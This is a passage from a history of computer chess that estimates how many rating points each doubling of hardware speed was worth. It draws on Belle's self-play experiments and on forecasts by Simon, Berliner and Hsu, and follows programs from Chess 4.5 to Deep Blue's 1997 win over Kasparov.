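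The opponents' inexperience against computers may have helped too. Hans Berliner, who led the work on a later chess machine called Hitech, attributes much of its early rise to opponents who threw away winning positions through careless play (*HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, 1988). Later, about a third of players refused to meet Hitech. About 80 per cent of the rest seemed well prepared, and some had collected all the Hitech games they could find. Hitech then took 30 months to gain about 100 points. The Minnesota players had little chance to prepare like this, but 16 games are too few to separate the effect of inexperience from luck.

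### What a doubling of speed was worth

Wall gives two unsourced estimates: 100 rating points for each doubling of computer speed, and 200 points for each fivefold increase. The first goes back to Monroe Newborn, who based it on programs that searched four to six ply. The second is probably a rule about search depth. Each additional ply requires a computer about five times as fast, according to *A short history of computer chess*, and programmers commonly valued a ply at one rating class, or 200 points.

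The two estimates are close. A fivefold increase in speed is 2.32 doublings, so a gain of 200 points works out to about 86 per doubling. Hsu and his colleagues also value a ply at 200 points, but they say an extra ply takes six times the speed, which gives 77 per doubling.

Moving the program to the Cyber 176 gave a tenfold increase in speed, or 3.32 doublings, which at these rates should add between 257 and 332 points. The program's rating rose by 491 points between the 1974 list and the press release of March 1977. The faster computer could account for more than half of that rise, leaving at least 159 points for better programming, unprepared opponents and luck.

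Weak programs gained much more from speed. In *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, Gillogly (1981) describes tests of TECH, a Class D program he had written at Carnegie-Mellon. Giving it 150 minutes instead of 120 for 50 moves added about 80 rating points. For a program, 25 per cent more time has the same effect as a computer 25 per cent faster, so this is roughly 250 points per doubling of speed. Gillogly expected the gain to level off a few rating classes higher.

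### Thompson's experiments with Belle

In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured the value of search depth directly by having the computer Belle play against itself. He and his colleague Joe Condon had built Belle with circuits designed for chess. Both sides used the same program, but one searched a ply deeper. Each match had 20 games, and the matches ran from three ply against four up to eight against nine. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, and the four-ply version scored 5½ against the five-ply version.

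The standard curve that relates ratings to results turns these scores into points. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives it in a form equivalent to this, where *p* is the stronger side's share of the points:

rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The four-ply version scored 16 out of 20, so *p* is 0.8 and the difference is 241 points. The five-ply version scored 14½, which gives a difference of 168 points. The average is close to the 200 points in the rule, although a single match of 20 games has a typical error of up to about 100 points.

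In a second experiment, every version from four to nine ply played 20 games against every other, for a total of 300 games. This time the gain from each extra ply shrank as the search got deeper. Regan says the decline began after seven ply, while Hsu and his colleagues say it began after eight.

The decline mattered for forecasts because it suggested that faster computers would bring smaller and smaller improvements. But both versions of Belle had the same chess knowledge and the same blind spots, so the results might not apply to other opponents. Hsu and his colleagues say that later games, including games against people, confirmed the gain of 200 points per ply at moderate depths, and that the decline did not appear when faster machines arrived. They had built some of those machines, but they also had the results as evidence.

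### How far away was a master?

A program rated 2070 needed another 130 points to become a Master. That is 1.3 doublings of computer speed at 100 points per doubling, or 1.5 at 86 points. Berliner later put Chess 4.6 at about 1900, which is 300 points short of Master. The table shows how much faster the computer would have had to be.

| Starting rating | 100 points per doubling | 86 points per doubling | 77 points per doubling |
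|---|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1900 | 8 times | 11 times | 15 times |

The forecast depends far more on the starting rating than on the rule. If the speed available to programmers doubled every two years, a program rated 2070 in early 1977 would have become a Master around 1980, and one rated 1900 between 1983 and 1985. The 2070 rating had a wide margin of error, so the evidence from 1977 was not enough to choose between these dates.

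### The forecasts

Fischer's 2800 was 600 points above the bottom of the Master band, so forecasting a master was very different from forecasting a world champion. In the best-known early forecast, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, told an operations research meeting in 1957 that a computer would be world champion before 1967. Marsland and Schaeffer (1990), in *ComputerChess History*, date the prediction to 1958, the year Simon and Allen Newell published the speech. They blame its failure on a gross underestimate of how complex human thought is. In 1966 programs still played like beginners, so Levy had good reason for his 1968 bet. The bet concerned an opponent well above the Master threshold but far below the champion.

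Frey, who was close to the program, was cautious even after the Minnesota win. In 1978 he called the recent progress encouraging, but wrote that the 1800 level at which Slate and Atkin had placed their program two years earlier was "clearly inconsistent" with the claim that a machine would soon be world champion. He looked to faster hardware for further progress. In July 1978 Slate was writing a new version, Chess 5.0, and Frey hoped it would run on a Cray-1, one of the most powerful computers of the time, in that summer's match with Levy. Levy instead played Chess 4.7, running on the Cyber 176.

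By the early 1980s, Thompson had roughly calculated that a program searching 12 or 13 ply would compete for the world title, though it might not win. Gillogly estimated in December 1981 that about 13 ply was the theoretical limit for TECH, even with some 400,000 parallel processors. He recalled that with more processors, the speed of light would have become an obstacle. He expected a program searching to that depth to find tactical ideas "deep enough to look like strategies".

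Berliner expected a computer champion by 1998 if the historical trend continued. The best program's rating had risen by 965 points in the 22 years to 1988, or about 45 points a year. In 1988 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. A computer called Deep Thought beat one in a tournament later that year.

In 1990, two groups with roots at Carnegie-Mellon still disagreed about whether speed would be enough. Berliner and his colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu and the other builders of Deep Thought projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 ply and followed some lines beyond 30 ply. Regan, who reports both forecasts, judges that the outcome fell between them.

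### The first masters

Cray Blitz, Robert Hyatt's program for a Cray supercomputer, won the 1981 Mississippi State Championship with a perfect score and a performance rating of 2258. By the federation's formula, its opponents averaged only about 1858, which is Class A. *Chess and Informatics* counts 1981 as the first year a computer had a master rating. Berliner wrote that Cray Blitz never did much on the human rating scale. He had built a rival machine, but Levy's 4–0 win over Cray Blitz in 1984 supports his claim.

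Belle has the stronger claim to be the first computer master. Hsu and his colleagues date its Master title to 1982, though other accounts give 1983. Berliner puts its highest rating at 2203. Both dates are close to the one extrapolated from a rating of 1900 and later than the one extrapolated from a rating of 2070.

Belle used far more speed than the extrapolation required. It examined 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, although a book cited in the forum thread *Question about Program called Belle* gives 110,000. Chess 4.5 probably examined between 1,500 and 3,600 a second in Minnesota. With the higher speed for Belle, the points gained per doubling were:

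| Rating of Chess 4.5 | Points gained by Belle | If Chess 4.5 examined 1,500 a second | If Chess 4.5 examined 3,600 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2070 | 133 | 20 | 24 |
| 1900 | 303 | 45 | 55 |

Using the lower speed for Belle raises the largest of these figures only to 61, still well below the rule's 86 or 100 points. The true gain was probably smaller still, because the federation had raised ratings to correct a long decline. Wright (1982), in *chess ratings, etc*, warned that ratings after about 1980 were not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

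Part of the shortfall may reflect the decline that Thompson had measured. Thompson also never worked for a high rating, and he later guessed that Belle's real strength was about 2300. At that strength, the gain over a rating of 1900 would be between 59 and 73 points per doubling at the higher speed. The two programs also used different chess knowledge, so their speeds in positions per second are not directly comparable.

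A fast search could still miss a great deal, as a game between Belle and Chess 4.7 showed in December 1978. Belle, which then examined about 5,000 positions a second, beat Chess 4.7, which examined 3,600. On its 21st move, Chess 4.7 searched for 888 seconds, nearly completing an eight-ply search, and chose a capture that Berliner said turned a sure win into a sure loss. Slate and Frey later wrote that Chess 4.7 had come close to the limit of its approach on a conventional supercomputer.

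By Berliner's calculation, Hitech reached a rating of 2405 in July 1988, after winning the Pennsylvania State Championship with 4½ points out of 5. That made it the first computer to become a Senior Master, a title the federation gives at 2400. In 48 rated games since August 1987, it had won all 15 against players below 2200 but scored 1 point out of 8 against players in the national top 50.

In 1988, Deep Thought achieved a rating above 2650 over 25 games, examining about 700,000 positions a second. Chess 4.7 was rated 2040 at 3,600 positions a second, so the gain was 610 points over 7.6 doublings of speed, or 80 points per doubling. This average is close to the old rule, but the gains were uneven. Belle gained much less than the rule predicted, and Deep Thought then gained about 450 points over Belle with little more than four times the speed. Improvements other than speed must explain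 most of that second gain.

### The world championship

On 11 May 1997, a year earlier than Berliner had forecast, IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second with 480 custom chips, and its basic search was about 12 ply deep, as Thompson had guessed.

The 1970s rule would have predicted a champion at a much lower speed. Raising a rating from 1900 to 2800 would take about 10.5 doublings of speed at 86 points each. Even if Chess 4.5 examined 3,600 positions a second, that many doublings would bring it to only about 5 million. Deep Thought 2 reached 3 to 5 million positions a second in the early 1990s, and its builders still estimated that it was about 200 points below Kasparov.

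An estimate that started from Deep Thought had been more accurate because that machine was closer to the goal. Kasparov was about 350 points stronger than Deep Thought in their 1989 exhibition match, and the estimate allowed another 200 because he had studied the machine's games. At 200 points a ply, closing a gap of 550 points takes about three more ply. Each ply needs six times the speed, so Deep Thought's 700,000 positions a second would have to rise by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, to about 150 million. Deep Blue's actual speed was a third higher.

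Speed was not the only change, however. Hsu writes that he put chess knowledge ahead of speed when designing the 1997 chips, because Kasparov had found and exploited the weaknesses of an earlier Deep Blue in 1996. The successful forecast therefore does not show that a faster Deep Thought would have won.

Regan has re-rated these machines by the quality of their moves instead of their results. His method rates Chess 4.7 at 2120 for its match with Levy and Deep Blue at 2850 for the 1997 match, a gain of about 46 points for each of the 15.8 doublings in speed between them. The margins of error are wide, 490 points either way for Chess 4.7 and 190 for Deep Blue, but the ratings do not depend on who the opponents were or how they reacted to playing a computer.

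Better software has since also made chess programs much stronger. In a 2014 experiment that Regan cites, a then-current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware 50 times as fast. By the rule of the 1970s, that hardware advantage should have been worth about 500 points. In 2017, according to Regan, the ratings from a competition between chess programs went no higher than 3230. The highest rating any person had reached by then was 2882, though ratings that programs earn against each other are not directly comparable with human ratings.
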